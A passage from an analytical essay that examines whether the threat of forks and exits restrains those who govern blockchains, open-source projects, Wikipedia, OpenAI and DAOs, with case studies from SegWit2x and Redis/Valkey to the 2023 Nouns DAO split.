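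Miners had another reason to give way. In the New York Agreement, companies that wanted larger blocks accepted SegWit in return for a hard fork to 2 MB within six months. These companies represented about 83% of Bitcoin's computing power and 20.5 million wallets, according to CryptoCoinsNews' *Bitcoin Scaling Agreement Officially Met Segwit 2MB Hard Fork*. CoinDesk's *Bitcoin's New Scaling 'Agreement'* reported that the agreement lowered the support needed for SegWit from 95% to 80%.

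*BIP 91* (Hilliard, 2017) set out the procedure for doing this. Once 269 blocks out of 336 supported it, which could happen in a little over two days, participating miners would reject any block without the SegWit marker. The remaining fifth of miners would then have to add the marker or lose their rewards, so 80% support could quickly become nearly 100%.

Each side later claimed credit for the outcome. According to Learn Bitcoin's *BIP 148 (UASF)*, BIP 148's supporters saw it as proof that nodes have the final say over Bitcoin's rules, while SegWit2x's organisers said their agreement had broken the deadlock.

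The dates partly support both claims. Miners could have supported SegWit from November 2016, but most did so only after the agreement promised them larger blocks. However, they had until 15 November 2017 to activate BIP 91, and they did so about a week before Fry's deadline. Hilliard had that deadline in mind, since on the day he proposed BIP 91 he also drafted a variant that required less support, with the stated purpose of preventing a split over BIP 148.

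The mailing-list discussion *The BIP148 chain split may be inevitable* (2017) opened on 9 June with a message arguing that BIP 91 would probably come too late. The message predicted that few businesses or users would join the BIP 148 chain and that the disruption would be bearable. The miners then moved faster than it had predicted. Fry's threat probably hurried them into a change that most had already accepted, but it is much less likely that the threat alone would have persuaded them.

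By 1 August, miners were already doing what BIP 148 required. The proposal took effect with hardly any consequences, as cryptonewz reported in *Bitcoin UASF Proposal Quietly Activates* (2017).

### Bitcoin Cash leaves anyway

Bitmain had answered Fry's threat with its own. In *UAHF*, Bitmain said it would prepare a hard fork in case BIP 148 split the chain, and accused some Core developers of sabotaging the New York Agreement. It called its plan a "user-activated hard fork". Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitmain Responds UASF Another Hard Fork Announcement* objected to the name because Bitmain alone would decide whether to activate the fork.

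The miners' support for SegWit removed the reason for this plan. Supporters of larger blocks still left on 1 August and started Bitcoin Cash, with blocks of up to 8 MB. They could copy the ledger but not take the name, and most of the computing power stayed with Bitcoin.

Bitcoin Cash did well for a few months. According to Kohn Faran and Granot, it held more than 20% of the combined market value at its peak in 2017, but only 0.33% by January 2025. Its share of users may be larger. Kohn Faran and Granot cite Metcalfe's law, which holds that a network's value grows with the square of its number of users. If that were true here, 0.33% of the value would correspond to about 5% of the users.

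The fork seems to have separated the two groups rather than restrained the Core developers. The prospect of losing these people had not led the developers to agree to 8 MB blocks, and the people who left preferred their own chain to waiting for the promised 2 MB. Their departure may also have made that promise easier to break, since some of those who cared most about larger blocks were no longer there to insist on it.

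### Why SegWit2x failed

The New York Agreement's signatories now had to deliver the second half of their bargain, a hard fork to 2 MB. They looked strong, with most of the mining power and many large businesses on their side. But many users and developers said they would keep the old rules, so the fork would probably split the chain. In this dispute, the companies proposing the change were trying to govern, and the threat of a split came from people who intended to keep the existing rules.

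Traders could price each side of the split in advance because the exchange Bitfinex sold contracts that would pay out in coins from one chain or the other. *Analyzing Bitcoin Consensus* reports a strong sell-off in the SegWit2x contracts.

A coin's low price matters to miners because they can move their machines to the other chain. Suppose traders expected a coin under the old rules to be worth $85 and a SegWit2x coin $15. Just after the split, a machine would find blocks equally often on either chain, so it would earn nearly six times as much under the old rules. A miner who had signed the agreement would give up most of his income for as long as he honoured it.

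In November 2017, less than six months after signing the agreement, its backers cancelled the fork. This is the clearest case of restraint in Bitcoin's history, because they had announced a decision and withdrew it when they faced the prospect of a damaging split. The prices also give a rough measure of how much support they lacked.

Besides the pressure from prices, the agreement faced a public backlash, and some companies withdrew because their own customers objected. One could call this voice rather than a fork threat, although the complaints carried more weight because customers could keep using the old chain. Kohn Faran and Granot say the agreement's failure made the Bitcoin Cash split inevitable, but Bitcoin Cash had split off three months before the cancellation.

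### Core, Knots and the split of August 2026

Nine years later, another group of Bitcoin users tried Fry's method with very different results. In 2025, version 30 of Bitcoin Core removed a limit on how much arbitrary data nodes would pass on in a field called OP_RETURN. People use Bitcoin's ledger to store pictures and text as well as payments. Critics regard the pictures and text as spam because every full node has to process them.

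The old limit applied only to passing transactions on, and nodes still accepted a larger one if a miner put it in a block. Critics could therefore keep the limit on their own computers without splitting the ledger, and many did so by switching to Bitcoin Knots, an alternative version of the software. Bitaroo's *What the Beep Is BIP 110* put Knots at about 21–22% of public nodes in April 2026, up from single digits a few months earlier. Core still had about 78%.

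Supporters of BIP-110 wanted a rule that would bind miners as well. The proposal would have capped most data fields at 256 bytes and OP_RETURN entries at 83 bytes for about a year. They proposed it in October 2025 and released software to enforce it at the end of January 2026, according to dathonohm's request to add the change to Bitcoin Core, *ReducedData Temporary Softfork (BIP-110/RDTS)* (2026). ForkLog reported in *Bitcoin's BIP-110 Soft Fork Gains 3% Validator Support* that 729 of 24,482 nodes supported the proposal on 25 January and that none of the 20 largest mining pools showed interest.

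The proposal needed support from 55% of blocks. Like BIP 148, it set a date from which nodes running it would reject blocks that did not signal support. In the last period before that date, only 51 of 2,016 blocks (2.53%) signaled support. The deadline had not changed the rules or won much support from miners.

The supporters went ahead, and Bitcoin split on 8 August 2026. CVJ.CH's *Bitcoin-Spaltung durch BIP-110 friert nach zwei Blöcken ein* reports that BIP-110 nodes rejected a block from the mining pool AntPool and followed one from a group called Roughnecks. Their chain gained a second block and then stalled. Roughnecks stopped mining early the next morning. By that afternoon the BIP-110 chain was 111 blocks behind the main chain, whose users had noticed no difference.

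The chain inherited Bitcoin's rule that the difficulty of finding a block adjusts only after a full period of 2,016 blocks. The supporters had a complete copy of the ledger, but with 2.53% of the previous computing power, they would take an average of about six and a half hours to add each block. The first adjustment would therefore take about 18 months, though Bitcoin Magazine's *BIP110 Stalls Bitcoin Miners Do Not Follow* cites estimates ranging from under a year to decades.

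The 2026 threat failed because Bitcoin's miners and businesses did not depend on the people making it. In 2017, companies with about 83% of the computing power had accepted SegWit before Fry's deadline, but in 2026 there was no comparable agreement for the deadline to speed up. The supporters' willingness to carry out the threat made little difference because their departure did almost no harm to everyone else.

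It also mattered that people who shared the goal of BIP-110's supporters disliked their method. Michael Saylor, chairman of the bitcoin-holding company Strategy, and Adam Back of the Bitcoin company Blockstream publicly opposed BIP-110. Bitcoin Magazine reports that they objected less to limiting data than to an activation method they thought would cause a split. Maxwell had made a similar objection to BIP 148.

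The two sides then disputed what to call the stalled chain. Murch (2026), a Bitcoin developer, argued on the mailing list that the network had rejected BIP-110 and that the minority chain was a separate coin, so discussion of it no longer belonged in the repository for Bitcoin proposals. He wanted the proposal marked as closed. Faridi (2026) reported in *Bitcoin Improvement Proposal* that by 20 August some supporters of the proposal were preparing to revive the chain, and warned that payments on one chain might again take effect on the other.

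Bitcoin's growth has also made it harder for some investors to take part in a split. Many now own bitcoin through investment funds rather than holding it themselves. *Analyzing Bitcoin Consensus* quotes the terms of BlackRock's fund, which let its sponsor decide which chain counts as Bitcoin and require the fund to give up any coins it receives from a fork. An investor in such a fund could support a fork's new rules and still have no new coins to keep or sell.

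### Steem and the buyer who was left behind

A fork can also omit some of what the old ledger recorded. Steem was a social media blockchain whose users earned coins for popular posts. Coin holders elected 20 main "witnesses" to produce its blocks, with votes weighted by the number of coins they held. The company Steemit owned a large stake from the network's early days, and had said it would use this stake to develop the network, not to control it.

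In early 2020 Justin Sun, founder of another blockchain, Tron, bought Steemit and its stake. The witnesses feared he would use the stake to take over, so they changed the software to freeze his coins. Sun then got several exchanges to vote with coins their customers had deposited. These votes replaced the witnesses with others who unfroze his coins.

Some of the exchanges withdrew their votes after customers protested. But within weeks of the takeover, the former witnesses and their supporters launched Hive, a copy of Steem that kept its posts and most of its balances but left out Steemit's stake. Sun still controlled Steem, but many of the people he had hoped to govern could now use Hive instead.

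Excluding the buyer's stake from the fork made it more attractive to everyone else. Suppose the buyer owns 20 out of 100 coins. On a fork without his stake, someone with 8 coins would own 8 of 80, so her share would rise from 8% to 10%. Even if her old coins became worthless, she would break even as long as the new network was worth 80% as much as the old one. A majority could also exclude an ordinary member's stake in the same way.

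The possibility of a fork clearly failed to deter Sun. He had already paid for the stake, and giving up its votes would have meant losing much of what he had bought. He may also have thought that control of the company, its website and its name would keep users on Steem. The fork let people who objected to Sun leave, but it did not change how he governed.

Bitcoin Cash had a similar dispute in November 2020. One team of developers wanted 8% of mining rewards to pay for its work, and most of the community saw this as a tax. The developers went ahead, and few miners or users followed them. As with Hive, the prospect of losing members did not stop the developers from trying, but those who disagreed could avoid paying.

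### Uniswap's protocol fee

Holders of Uniswap's voting token waited years before using their power to take a share of trading fees. Traders on the exchange's second version pay a 0.3% fee, and the token holders can divert a sixth of it, or 0.05% of the trade, from the liquidity providers.

Those who govern Uniswap had good reason to worry about its liquidity providers. In 2020 a copy called SushiSwap drew away a large amount of Uniswap's liquidity by offering its own tokens to people who moved their deposits. Uniswap later released its third version under a licence that temporarily prevented commercial copies, which made a repeat harder.

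But the holders also had legal reasons to wait. A token that pays its owners part of an exchange's income looks more like company stock, and American regulators might have treated it as such. Fear of a lawsuit could therefore explain the long delay equally as well as fear of a fork.

Hajjar's model of the Grim Forker gives an estimate of how much trade the protocol fee would drive away. With a trading fee of 0.3% and a protocol fee of 0.05%, that estimate depends on how many traders insist on using the larger pool.

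| Traders who insist on the larger pool | Uniswap's share of trade | Uniswap's share of deposits |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 60% | 56% |
| 5% | falls towards 0 | falls towards 0 |

Hajjar guessed that 20% of traders insist on the larger pool. In his model, Uniswap could switch on the fee without losing any trade if at least a sixth of traders do. If his guess is right, the holders had little reason to fear a copy, and their delay needs some other explanation. But the threat was serious if the true figure is 10%.

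The size of Uniswap's deposits after the switch can't settle this alone, because deposits lose value whenever coin prices fall. A fairer test would compare Uniswap's share of deposits with the shares held by exchanges that charge no protocol fee, for the same token pairs. It would also have to count providers who moved to another version of Uniswap, since they avoided the fee without leaving.

### Which cases show restraint

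| Dispute | What the governing body did before a split | What the case shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum, 2016 | Went ahead with the rescue | Separation |
| SegWit, 2017 | Miners accepted it before the deadline | Fits restraint or a bargain |
| Bitcoin Cash, 2017 | Core developers kept their position | Separation |
| SegWit2x, 2017 | Its backers cancelled the change | Restraint |
| Steem, 2020 | The buyer used his votes to take control | Separation |
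| Uniswap | Token holders delayed the fee for years | Fits restraint or legal caution |
| BIP-110, 2026 | Bitcoin's rules stayed the same | Separation that almost immediately stalled |

A fork threat clearly worked in only one of the seven disputes. That is a poor record, but the list leaves out any threats that worked before a dispute became famous.

In both the SegWit2x dispute and the Ethereum rescue, a large part of the network wanted to change the rules, and dissenters only had to keep running the old software. Ethereum's developers could proceed because most users and businesses were likely to follow them. SegWit2x's backers had the support of most miners, but traders expected its coins to be worth much less than those under the old rules. Dissenters could stay on the old chain in both cases, but this gave them power over the decision only when enough buyers were expected to join them.

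## What splits in software projects and organisations show

Open-source software has a much longer record of splits than blockchains do, so it gives a better idea of how forks usually start and end. Robles and González-Barahona (2012), in *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks*, searched the English Wikipedia and found 220 forks that had their own name, website and developers. Only 13 happened before 1998. From 2003 there were around 20 a year, although the number of open-source projects was growing much faster than the number of forks.

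Developers most often forked for technical reasons (60 forks), typically because they wanted a feature that the maintainers would not accept. Another 44 forks continued a project that its owners had abandoned or seemed likely to abandon. In 29 cases the developers who left wanted the community to have more influence, and 16 forks followed other disagreements within the team. Discontent with how projects were run therefore explains about a fifth of the forks. The true share is probably higher, because Robles and González-Barahona gave each fork one main reason when many had several. For example, they counted Carrier, a fork of the messaging program Pidgin, as technical because Pidgin's developers had refused to let users resize the text input box, but they noted that the dispute was about more than that.

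| Outcome | Forks |
|---|---|
| Both versions continued | 95 |
| The original ended and the fork continued | 65 |
| The fork ended and the original continued | 30 |
| Both ended | 19 |
| The two merged again | 7 |
| Other | 2 |

The 65 originals that ended include the 44 that were already failing. That leaves 21 of the 174 cases, or about one in eight, in which a fork outlived a project that had not been in trouble. A maintainer might accept those odds rather than give way. The leavers' odds also look reasonable, but are probably worse than these cases suggest, because few people write Wikipedia articles about forks that nobody used.

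Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner (2020), in *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?*, looked for forks on GitHub instead. GitHub had 47 million copies labelled as forks in June 2019, and their program identified 15,306 of them, about one in 3,000, as independent projects. In 14,254 cases, the original was still active at the time of the split. Of these, both versions stayed active in only 5%, compared with 44% of the forks on Wikipedia, and the fork outlived the original in 51%. Those forks didn't necessarily draw users away, since the sample includes many small projects that their owners might have given up anyway.

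Zhou and colleagues also interviewed 18 developers. More than half had copied the project to contribute to the original, and split off after the maintainers ignored or rejected their work. Several maintainers had thought about how to avoid being forked, and mentioned answering people promptly, making decisions openly and being willing to add features. One maintainer of an image editor tried to do this himself. Fogel claims that leaders compromise before a fork happens. These interviews are rare direct evidence of something like this in ordinary times, though they come from only a few people describing their own good behaviour.

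### Three companies that restricted their licences

Companies that own open-source projects often earn money by selling a hosted version, which customers use over the internet. Under an open licence, a competitor such as Amazon can sell a hosted version too, without paying for the software's development. Some owners have responded by putting new versions under a licence that restricts competitors, which they can do if outside contributors have given them the necessary rights. But they can't withdraw the open licence from versions they have already published, so anyone can fork the last open version.

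Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, counts about 18 projects whose owners have made this change since 2018, and found lasting forks of only five, so a company considering the change could hope to avoid a lasting fork. Foster compares three projects that did have one: Elastic's search engine, Elasticsearch; HashiCorp's Terraform, a program for setting up servers; and Redis, a fast database owned by a company of the same name.

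| | Elasticsearch | Terraform | Redis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence restricted | 3 February 2021 | 10 August 2023 | 20 March 2024 |
| Fork | OpenSearch, 12 April 2021 | OpenTofu, 25 August 2023 | Valkey, 28 March 2024 |
| Main backers of the fork | Amazon | Spacelift, Env0 and Scalr | Amazon, Google and others |
| Regular outside contributors before the change | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Regular outside contributors after the change | 2 | 2 | 0 |
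| Open licence restored | August 2024 | No | May 2025 |

(A regular contributor made at least ten changes to Elasticsearch, or at least five to Terraform or Redis. The periods are a year long, except that the last Redis figure covers six months.)

The possibility of a fork did not deter any of the three companies. Elastic had good reason to expect one, because Amazon had sponsored its own distribution of Elasticsearch since 2019, according to Willison's *elasticsearch is open source again*. By the time OpenTofu began, more than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals had signed an appeal asking HashiCorp to restore the open licence. Redis promised in 2018 to keep its main program under its open licence, but later broke that promise.

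HashiCorp and Elastic could lose users to a fork, but they had very few outside programmers who might leave. None of OpenTofu's 31 regular contributors had worked on Terraform before, so they had to learn the code as they went. Employees of one company, Spacelift, did more than half of their work, measured in lines of code.

Redis depended much more on outsiders. In the year before the change, its 12 regular outside contributors made 54% of all changes to the code, although Redis's employees wrote more lines. Within six months of the change, all 12 had stopped contributing regularly. According to Foster, 18 of Valkey's first 29 regular contributors had worked on Redis. Techzine's *Valkey* reports that two of Redis's five maintainers had also come from outside the company. Both helped found the fork.

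A project can lose almost everyone to a fork. The developers of XFree86, which drew windows on the screens of Linux computers, adopted a more restrictive licence in 2004. Most of the companies and programmers who relied on it switched to a fork called X.Org, and work on XFree86 ended.

HashiCorp also challenged its fork, OpenTofu, on legal grounds, accusing it of copying code that was no longer under the open licence. According to *Why Open Source Forking Is a Hot-Button Issue* (Brock, 2024), HashiCorp soon withdrew the claim because the public record showed that the code dated from before the licence change. An owner who wants to make leaving harder can do little about code it has already released under an open licence.

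### Why two of them turned back

There is only weak evidence that lost revenue leads companies to restore open licences. RedMonk's *software licensing changes and their impact on financial outcomes* (2024) compared the published accounts of Elastic, HashiCorp and two other companies before and after their licence changes. Revenue kept growing at much the same rate. HashiCorp's market value fell after the change, yet it is the one that kept its restrictive licence. RedMonk had only a few companies to examine, some of them its own clients, and could not know how fast they would have grown without the changes.

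Redis is privately owned, so it has no published accounts to compare. Blocks and Files' *Redis hits $300M ARR as AI workloads drive growth* (2026) puts its annual recurring revenue at over $300 million, up from $200 million when its chief executive, Rowan Trollope, joined in 2022. Revenue grew, but the two figures are more than three years apart, so they could easily miss a bad year after the fork.

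The size of the forks' backers fits the pattern better. Amazon supported OpenSearch and Valkey, whose rivals restored an open licence, while OpenTofu's backers were much smaller companies. A large cloud company can pay programmers to maintain a fork and offer it to its existing customers. Cloud.gov, the US government's cloud platform, is replacing Redis with Valkey on a service it gets from Amazon. It cites the 2024 licence change and has given customers until 15 January 2027 to move, according to Linuxiac's *US Government's Cloud.gov Drops Redis in Favor of Valkey*.

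With only three companies to compare, many other differences between them could explain the pattern equally well. For example, IBM agreed to buy HashiCorp in 2024 and completed the purchase in early 2025, so the decision soon passed to a new owner with a very different business.

Elastic and Redis both described forks of their software in favourable terms, which counts against the view that the threat of a fork should have restrained them. Elastic wrote in August 2024 that customers had been confusing Amazon's service with its own, and that it had changed the licence "knowing it would result in a fork". Amazon was by then committed to OpenSearch, its separately named fork, so Elastic felt safe returning to an open licence. Trollope (2025), in *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license*, likewise counted it a success that Amazon and Google now maintained their own fork.

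On this account, the companies wanted some of their most powerful users to leave, so they would have welcomed a threat from those users to do so.

The companies had a strong incentive to present the outcome as what they had wanted all along. Elastic's account is still plausible, since the company had also been in a legal dispute with Amazon over the name and lost hardly any outside contributors. Redis's account leaves more out. The people who left had been doing much of the programming on Redis, and Trollope admitted that the change had damaged relations with the community.

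Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis, writes that when he returned to the company in late 2024, many employees already preferred an open licence, the AGPL, and the company had been debating the issue for a long time. He supported them, partly because he wanted his own new code to be open. He thought programmers had never accepted the restrictive licence. He doesn't mention Valkey as a reason for the change, but a popular fork would have made it harder for his opponents to argue that users didn't care.

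Linuxiac's *Welcome Back to the Open-Source Family, Redis* (2025) suggests another motive for Redis's return to open source. Several versions of Linux had replaced Redis with Valkey in the software they offer, so Redis was no longer the first such program many developers would come across. This is a journalist's guess, but it would explain why Redis returned after 13 months when Elastic had taken three and a half years.

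Redis adopted the AGPL rather than restoring its old licence, which had let competitors do almost anything with the code. The AGPL requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to publish the modifications. Contributors also still sign an agreement that would let Redis change the licence again. Drew DeVault gives this as a reason not to go back, according to Root.cz's *Redict končí, jeho autor doporučuje přejít na Valkey*. DeVault started Redict, another fork of Redis, which ended because too few people joined. He recommends that its users move to Valkey.

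Valkey has continued as a separate project. By May 2025 it had more than 700 contributors, according to The Stack's *redis reverts to open source*, and the Linux Foundation's *Valkey 9.2 Lowers Cost of AI Workloads On Existing Infrastructure* (2026) announced a new version in November 2026. Redis can use Valkey's code because Valkey kept the old licence, but Valkey can't use Redis's new code.

Competition from the fork may have influenced Redis in smaller ways. Before the split, Amazon offered Redis a feature that shows which parts of a database are busiest, and Redis turned it down. Valkey adopted it, and Redis later built something similar. This account comes from a Techzine interview with a Valkey co-founder who works for Amazon, and Redis may have had other reasons for building it. But a company has reason to reconsider a feature once its customers can get it elsewhere.

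### When the two sides needed each other

Reunions are rare, but two well-known forks ended with the original project accepting the leavers' way of running things. The Free Software Foundation owned GCC, a program that turns source code into software a computer can run. Developers who found GCC's maintainers slow and too cautious about accepting changes started a fork called EGCS in 1997. It improved quickly, and in April 1999 the Foundation made the EGCS team the official maintainers of GCC. Robles and González-Barahona attribute this to the fork's technical superiority. The fork's code became the new GCC, and the old code was abandoned.

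Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, had a similar dispute. Joyent, the company that controlled the project, set up an advisory board in October 2014 after contributors complained about slow releases and their lack of influence. Several leading contributors thought this was not enough and soon started a fork called io.js. In 2015 Joyent agreed to hand Node.js to an independent foundation, which io.js also joined. The combined version came out that September, under a technical committee that no single company controlled.

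The governing bodies in these disputes still owned a name that users trusted, but many of the people who did the work had left and would have had to persuade users to learn a new name. Each side therefore had something the other wanted. Elastic, by contrast, had kept both its name and nearly all its programmers when Amazon left, so it had little reason to offer Amazon a share in running the project.

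At the journals that Cumming studied, owners hardly ever reversed a decision after the editors had resigned. GCC and Node.js are exceptions, but only seven of the Wikipedia forks rejoined their originals. A fork can also end because the original improves. The developers of Linux once maintained their own version of glibc, a collection of basic functions that most Linux programs use, but gave it up after glibc's maintainers improved the original. The maintainers could not use the fork's improvements because nobody could establish who had written them and therefore who owned the copyright.

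### RubyGems and control of the server

Programmers who use the Ruby language download packages of ready-made code, called gems, from RubyGems.org. The non-profit Ruby Central pays for the site. In September 2025 it took control of the project's code on GitHub and removed several longtime maintainers, saying it needed to protect the site against attacks. The maintainers objected that the code belonged to the community, not to Ruby Central.

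Some of them launched a rival site, gem.coop, in early October. Copying the existing gems was easy because they were public, and a programmer could switch to the new site by changing a line in a file. But authors were still publishing new gems on RubyGems.org, so gem.coop had to keep copying from it. Replacing RubyGems.org would mean persuading thousands of authors to publish somewhere else.

Less than two weeks after gem.coop opened, Yukihiro Matsumoto, who created Ruby, announced that the language's core developers would take over the code of RubyGems. Ruby Central would keep running the website and help manage the code. This ended Ruby Central's sole control of the code, as critics had wanted, but did not reinstate the maintainers who had set up the rival site.

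The timing suggests the fork may have hurried the settlement. However, programmers had been protesting loudly since September, and the core developers might have stepped in to calm the dispute even if nobody had opened a new site. Gem.coop did not deter Ruby Central from removing the maintainers, because they set it up afterwards.

### The Spanish Wikipedia and advertising

In February 2002, Wikipedia still belonged to Bomis, a small internet company that could no longer afford to pay Larry Sanger, the encyclopedia's chief organiser. Sanger mentioned that Bomis might start selling advertisements on the site, which could pay for his job. The unpaid contributors to the Spanish edition did not want a company to profit from their work, and they wanted more control over their edition. Most of them left that month and took copies of their articles to a new site, the Enciclopedia Libre, which the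 University of Seville hosted.

Wikipedia never sold advertisements. Later in 2002 its co-founder Jimmy Wales said it would not, and the site moved from a .com address to .org. In 2003 he set up the non-profit Wikimedia Foundation to run it. In an interview in the same collection as Tkacz's essay on forks, Edgar Enyedy, who helped lead the fork, credits the fork with keeping Wikipedia free of advertising.

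The order of events and the size of the loss both support him. The Spanish edition was nearly empty after the split, and the Enciclopedia Libre remained larger for a couple of years. Anyone considering advertisements on the other editions could see that those editions risked a similar loss.

But Sanger had only raised advertising as a possibility, and Bomis had not yet decided anything. Contributors in other languages also disliked the idea, so Wales might have dropped it without the fork. Advertising also paid badly after the collapse of internet companies in 2000 and 2001. Internal messages in which Bomis weighed the likely income against the risk of further departures would be better evidence than the order of events. Without them, it seems fair to say that the fork strengthened an already common objection, but not that it decided the matter.

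### OpenAI's staff and the move to Microsoft

An AI company's computers are much harder to copy than an encyclopedia. On Friday 17 November 2023, the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday, most of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 eventually signed. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

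The employees were threatening to join an organisation that Microsoft would set up for them. Microsoft had announced that Altman would lead a new research group there, and it offered jobs at their existing pay to all who wanted to follow him. It also supplied the computers that ran OpenAI's systems and had rights to use much of OpenAI's technology. A move to Microsoft would therefore have come close to a fork, even though the employees could not legally have taken OpenAI's code and data with them.

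The letter's growing list of signatures also made it easier to sign. In the community of 1,000 described earlier, each of the 600 unhappy members was afraid of leaving alone. OpenAI's employees could see the number of signatures rise past 500 and then 700, and newspapers reported the count. Even Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed. The signatories wrote only that they might resign, so none of them was bound to do it. But by Monday evening, an employee who resigned could expect many colleagues to do the same, possibly so many that anyone who stayed would find the office nearly empty.

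How much the board depended on its staff is more debatable. The directors had a duty to a charitable mission, and three of the four who dismissed Altman came from outside the company and held no shares in it, so those three would not have lost money if its value fell. According to the letter, the directors had told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed could be consistent with that mission. Yet a board with no researchers could do very little to develop AI safely, which was its purpose. Letting the staff leave might only have moved them to Microsoft, where the board would have had no control over them.

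It is less certain that the employees would have gone. Many stood to make a great deal of money from a planned sale of their OpenAI shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and they would have lost this chance if the company collapsed. This gave them a strong reason to sign a letter that might save it, whether or not they wanted to work for Microsoft. Besides the staff's threat, the directors also faced pressure from investors to bring Altman back.

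Even so, OpenAI's board reversed a decision it had already announced, within days of receiving a specific threat and before any mass departure. SegWit2x is the closest parallel among the blockchain disputes, though its backers withdrew a change that had not yet taken effect. The OpenAI board's job was to supervise the chief executive, but the threat forced it to back down and left him in a stronger position than before.

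## Exit rights written into the rules

OpenAI's employees could threaten to leave together because Microsoft had offered jobs to all of them. Most unhappy members of a community have no such offer. They have to find one another, work out what they can take, and leave before the decision they object to takes effect. Some blockchain-based organisations have tried to settle these problems in advance by giving members a right to leave with a share of the organisation's money.

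A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) keeps its money in a program on a blockchain, and its members vote on how to spend it, usually with one vote per token. The DAO, the fund that Ethereum's developers rescued in 2016, was an early example. If the program also contains a rule for paying members who leave, no treasurer can refuse to pay a member who has fallen out with the majority.

A right to leave is useful only if members have time to use it. *SoK* (Kiayias and Lazos, 2022) describes an attack on the project Beanstalk, in which someone briefly borrowed enough money to get a majority of the votes, passed his own proposal and quickly carried it out. Other projects, such as Compound, require a delay before any decision takes effect.

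### How ragequit works

MolochDAO, a fund for Ethereum development, combined a waiting period with a right to leave in 2019 and called the result ragequit. It usually works like this:

1. A member proposes a payment, and the others vote on it for a week.
2. If the proposal passes, the program waits another week before paying.
3. During that second week, members who did not vote for the payment can give up their shares and take the same fraction of the treasury.
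4. The program makes the payment from whatever money remains.

Members who vote for a payment have to stay until it goes through, so they can't approve an expense and leave others to bear it. The proposal also fails if so many members leave that less than a third of the shares remain.

Suppose the forum's 1,000 members own equal shares of its $30,000, and 600 of them vote to spend $12,000 on a redesign that the other 400 think is worthless.

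| | Nobody can leave | All 400 opponents leave |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury before the payment | $30,000 | $18,000 |
| Treasury after the payment | $18,000 | $6,000 |
| Value of each remaining share | $18 | $10 |
| Cost to each supporter | $12 | $20 |

If the redesign is worth $15 to each supporter, supporters will vote for it when opponents have to help pay, but not when opponents can leave. Ragequit also makes theft unprofitable. If a majority of 600 members could divide the whole treasury among themselves, each would get $50. If the other 400 leave first with their shares, each member of the majority gets $30, which is what their own share was already worth.

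An opponent doesn't need anyone else to join her, because she receives her $30 whether or not the others leave. This removes the coordination problem that can keep hundreds of unhappy people in place, but she leaves with money instead of a community. She also has to act during the second week. If she misses it because she is on holiday, she pays for the redesign along with everyone who stayed.

### The Nouns fork

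Nouns DAO tried to let members leave together. It auctions one cartoon picture a day, called a Noun, and puts the proceeds in its treasury. Each Noun carries one vote. By 2023 the treasury held around $50 million, and members were quarrelling over how to spend it. *A $27M Crypto Loss Reveals a Toxic Mix of Money-Hungry Traders* (Nelson, 2023) reports that the DAO had spent over $26 million on marketing, including $90,000 to name a species of frog. It had also repeatedly paid for children's eye tests and glasses. One camp wanted to make Nouns famous, while the other thought a Noun should sell for at least its share of the treasury and blamed the spending for keeping the price lower.

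In December 2022 two of the project's engineers proposed a right to leave. They presented it as a defence against anyone who bought a majority of the votes and an alternative to the foundation's veto.

Nouns DAO's *Introducing Nouns Fork* (2023) describes the design. An owner who wants to leave places her Noun in a holding contract, where it can't vote. She can take it back until enough others have joined her. Once the contract holds 20% of all Nouns, anyone can start the fork. Other owners then have about seven days to join, and the DAO can't carry out any proposals in the meantime. The program creates a new DAO and gives it the leavers' share of the money, and the leavers receive new Nouns with the same pictures.

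The designers chose the 20% threshold because they wanted forks to be rare and large, which they hoped would prevent people from exploiting them for profit. But they let members of the new DAO ragequit one at a time. If 140 Nouns left and the owners of 130 then turned on the owners of the other ten, that minority would have too few Nouns to fork again. The designers also knew that an attacker could follow his victims into the fork, leaving ragequit as the victims' last resort.

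The DAO adopted these rules in August 2023, and owners reached the threshold within weeks. By 9 September, according to Nelson's earlier report, *NounsDAO Barrels Toward Treasury Split After NFT Holders Rally for 'Rage Quit'*, holders of 25% of Nouns had joined. By the split on 15 September, holders of 472 Nouns had joined, about 56% of the roughly 840 with a claim on the treasury. They took 16,750 ether, worth more than $27 million.

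Critics of the spending had good reason to leave once they knew that others were leaving. Suppose critics held 45 out of 100 votes, and some of them left, taking 20 votes with them. The other critics would then hold 25 of the remaining 80 votes, or 31%, and would find it harder to stop anything.

Most of the members who left did not want a new DAO either. Blockworks' *Nouns DAO fork loses half its treasury in 3 days* reported that the fork's treasury fell to 7,700 ether within three days, as members took 35.5 ether for each Noun they gave up. By 21 September they had withdrawn 62% of the money, and the fork never became a working community.

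### Dissent and arbitrage

Nouns had been selling for less than 30 ether in mid-August, so a trader who bought one then and collected 35.5 ether a month later made at least 5.5 ether. Buying something to sell it immediately at a higher known price elsewhere is called arbitrage, and here the treasury was in effect the buyer.

It is hard to say how many of the 472 Nouns left for this reason. Blurr, the trader who brought the most Nouns to the fork, bought 44 in August after concluding that the DAO would have to allow a fork. Another trader, DCFGod, owned 28. If both traders brought all of these Nouns, they account for about 15% of the total. Hong Kim, a board member of the Nouns Foundation, told Nelson that arbitrageurs had bought most of the Nouns auctioned in 2023. With one auction a day, they would have bought at least about 125 by the time of the fork. If they kept those Nouns and joined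 the fork, that would be more than a quarter of the Nouns that left. Traders also bought from existing owners, so the share could be much higher.

Owners also had real disagreements. On a page where they could say why they were leaving, many cited proposals to spend millions of dollars on a single picture from another collection, according to The Defiant's *Nouns NFT Holders Opt To ‘Rage Quit’ Through New Fork*. In *Mapping Partisan Fault Lines Within DAOs*, Lloyd, Ó Broin and Harrigan (2026) looked for signs of disagreement in the votes on 330 proposals before the split. They measured how often each pair of active voters disagreed, then had a program group the voters without knowing who would later leave. In the last 44 proposals, 90% of the future leavers fell into the same group, compared with 47% when the votes were shuffled at random. On one proposal they examined closely, the program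 put 14 of 15 future leavers in the same group.

Those who later left had also become more active. On average, fewer than two of them voted on each proposal before 22 March 2023, and more than eight did afterwards.

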